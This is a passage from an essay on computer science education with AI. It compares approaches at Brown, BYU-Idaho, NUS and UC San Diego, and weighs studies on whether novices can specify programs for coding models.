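The fourth mistake is a problem for both courses. Wrenn and Krishnamurthi point out in *Executable Examples for Programming Problem Comprehension* that a student who writes her code and her tests from the same misunderstanding will see every test pass. Somebody else's examples can reveal the misunderstanding. Brown University's *For Visitors* (2026) describes a "TestFest" in Agentic Studio, where every student's code ran against every other student's tests. A course without AI could do the same.

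### What the Singapore workshops would keep

*Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026) gives recommendations from two workshops that the National University of Singapore (NUS) and Google held. The first was a three-day workshop in November 2025 for 30 teachers and people from industry. In January 2026, 60 students and recent graduates attended the second, which lasted one day.

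Both groups wanted to keep mathematics, algorithms, data structures and the skill of breaking a problem into parts, because people need them to check what AI produces. The students added debugging, operating systems and networks. Both wanted less memorising of syntax, and the report also gives less importance to memorising libraries and to the choice of programming language. In the village hall exercise, it would matter less whether a student remembers how to write `merged[-1][1]` and more whether she thinks of the short booking inside the long one. But it's hard to teach her to spot that case without teaching a fair amount of syntax, since she has to read that line to see what goes wrong.

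The faculty group also wanted students to learn several ways of checking code, from reviews and tests to formal proofs that a program meets its specification. The group called this a lasting advantage over machines, which it said can't yet prove their code correct. That reason has already weakened, because AI systems now write proofs that other software can check. But somebody still has to decide what a proof should show, so learning to write specifications seems more likely to stay useful than learning to write proofs.

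The recommendations on timing could support either university's approach. The faculty group wanted AI tools in courses from the start, so that beginners could work on bigger and more motivating projects, but wanted students to hand low-level coding to AI only after learning the fundamentals. One proposal avoids the choice by having first-year students work out the specification of a finished program. Participants chose to attend and were probably already interested in AI, and the organisers acknowledge that nobody has tested the proposals.

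### Can beginners specify what they can't write?

Brown's approach depends on novices being able to describe a program precisely and judge the result. Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024), in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, tested the first skill with 120 students who had finished one programming course. Each student got eight problems like those in the course, presented through examples of inputs and correct outputs, with no written description to copy. They had to write a prompt that would make a model produce the right function. Software checked the code, and students could revise their prompts and try again. They solved 57% of the problems.

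That is a poor result for such familiar material, especially since the students didn't have to spot errors themselves. Nguyen and colleagues cite a smaller study in which 19 students spent a week building Minesweeper with Copilot, and many accepted incorrect code. A complete novice would presumably do worse at both tasks.

Better models would raise the 57%, but perhaps less than one might expect, because much of the trouble was missing information. *Substance Beats Style* (2024) examined 1,749 prompts by students who had taken one course. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026) summarises its findings: success depended on how much relevant information a prompt contained, not on technical vocabulary, and rewording a failed prompt without adding information rarely helped. A stronger model can fill in missing details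 more sensibly, but the prompt still has to state what a particular caretaker wants.

Students might improve with practice, which these studies didn't provide. *Porpoise* (Krishnamurthi, Thießen and Vahrenhold, 2025) describes a tool that lets novices practise writing descriptions of functions for a model. The researchers tried it at two universities and call their findings "somewhat positive but mixed".

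Agentic Studio provides a little more evidence, though its students weren't novices and the analysis isn't finished. The teachers had students ask Claude Code for a Tetris in which the pieces rise instead of falling, because ordinary Tetris was too easy for the agent. Claude made mistakes on this version, many of them visible on the screen. Most students took up testing and design practices during the course. But most worried that they didn't understand their own code, and most were concerned that beginners would learn less if introductory courses used agents.

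So beginners can specify simple things, with effort, and can catch visible mistakes. Mistakes like the missing hour in the hall bookings are harder to catch, because the program runs and the output looks reasonable. Fisler hopes to use the autumn 2026 course to answer several questions, including whether novices can learn to specify systems slightly beyond what they could program.

### The Copilot course at San Diego

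The best-documented first programming course with AI is at the University of California San Diego. It started in 2023 with about 550 students, according to the Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Integrating generative AI into introductory programming classes*, and introduced GitHub Copilot in the first week. *Integrating Large Language Models and Evaluating Student Outcomes* (Vadaparty, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes its results.

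The teachers spent less time on writing code from scratch and more on reading and testing code and splitting large problems into functions small enough for Copilot. Students could use Copilot on three open-ended projects, but these were worth only 10% of the grade. About half the grade came from supervised exam questions without AI, and the teachers encouraged students to do most of their homework without AI too.

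In the final exam, 535 students answered questions that an earlier study had given to students in several countries before AI assistants existed. Their results were similar to the earlier study's averages on nearly every question. They did 11% better on one that asked them to explain a piece of code in plain English, though an error in the question left only 250 usable answers.

This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison is weak. San Diego's students may be stronger or weaker than the international average, and no group took a traditional version of the course at the same time. Five of the seven questions asked students to trace code and two asked them to explain it. None tested writing code, the skill that the teachers had deliberately cut back on. The paper also doesn't report how students did in later courses, where a gap in that skill would show.

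In an open question at the end of the course, 25% of the 315 students who answered said they relied on Copilot too much, and 14% said it was getting in the way of learning. One said they had turned it off after two or three weeks and knew classmates who couldn't code because of it. Vadaparty and colleagues suggest that the AI-free exams may have made students see a normal professional tool as a crutch. That may be part of the explanation, but when a student says she can't write a program without Copilot, that is also evidence of how much she has learned.

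Students with earlier programming experience scored about three points higher on exams, and Black, Latino, Native American and Pacific Islander students scored about eight points lower. Neither gap was detectable in the project grades. Vadaparty and colleagues hope that such projects can reduce old inequalities, but nearly everyone scored highly on them, so the grades couldn't show differences in understanding. Only 207 students supplied the information for this analysis.

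Outside San Diego the evidence is thinner. Nguyen and colleagues describe an experiment in which children aged 10 to 17 worked through 45 problems over several weeks, 33 with access to Codex, an early code-writing model, and 36 without. The results suggested that Codex might help them learn, but the children had expert-written problem descriptions, which they copied word for word in 32% of their prompts, and instructors gave them feedback throughout. By contrast, *Changes in Coding Behavior and Performance Since the Introduction of LLMs* (2026), which covers several years of students, reports worse learning outcomes among those who probably used AI more. Struggling students may turn to AI more often, so this correlation doesn't show that AI harmed them.

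### Does practice by hand carry over?

BYU-Idaho's approach assumes that students who learn to code unaided will be better at directing AI later. Thorgeirsson and colleagues tested a similar idea in a preregistered study of 100 university students. The students described small applications to an agent, tried the result and asked for changes, without ever seeing the code. A person then scored the finished applications.

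Students who knew more computer science built better applications (a correlation of 0.39), and so did better writers (0.29). The link with computer science held up after the researchers controlled for general reasoning ability. The link is surprising because the students couldn't read the code, and it suggests that knowing how programs work helps people describe them and notice what's wrong. But computer science knowledge accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the quality of their applications. With 100 people, the gap between the two correlations could also be chance, so the study doesn't justify dropping writing from the curriculum.

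The study also can't show how students need to acquire the knowledge. Students who enjoy computers may have learned more and also be better at this sort of task. In the Trio trial, people who used AI learned less about a new library, which is some reason to think that early practice without AI builds understanding faster. But after a course with both Copilot and AI-free exams, the San Diego students could trace code about as well as earlier students. These results support having beginners write a good deal of code themselves and testing them without AI. They don't support any particular waiting period before students use AI, and a full year is a long wait for students who'll be applying for internships.

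A course that delays AI can still use the rest of Brown's proposal from the start. In her first month, a student can write examples for the village hall function on paper, exchange them with a classmate, and then write the loop herself. When she gets an agent later, she'll already be used to deciding what a program should do before anyone writes it. Brown's novice course differs mainly in that its students use chat tools while they are still learning to write loops, and that difference is small enough to test.

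Fisler has chosen not to compare the course with one in which students write all their code by hand. She says the comparison is hard without a control group and isn't the right question now, since agents aren't going away. She is right that it's hard, but every department that accepts her argument still has to decide how many weeks of hand-coding to keep. A university with 550 beginners could randomly assign half of its class sections to start using AI in the first week and half in the sixth, then compare how the two groups do in the next course, with and without an agent.
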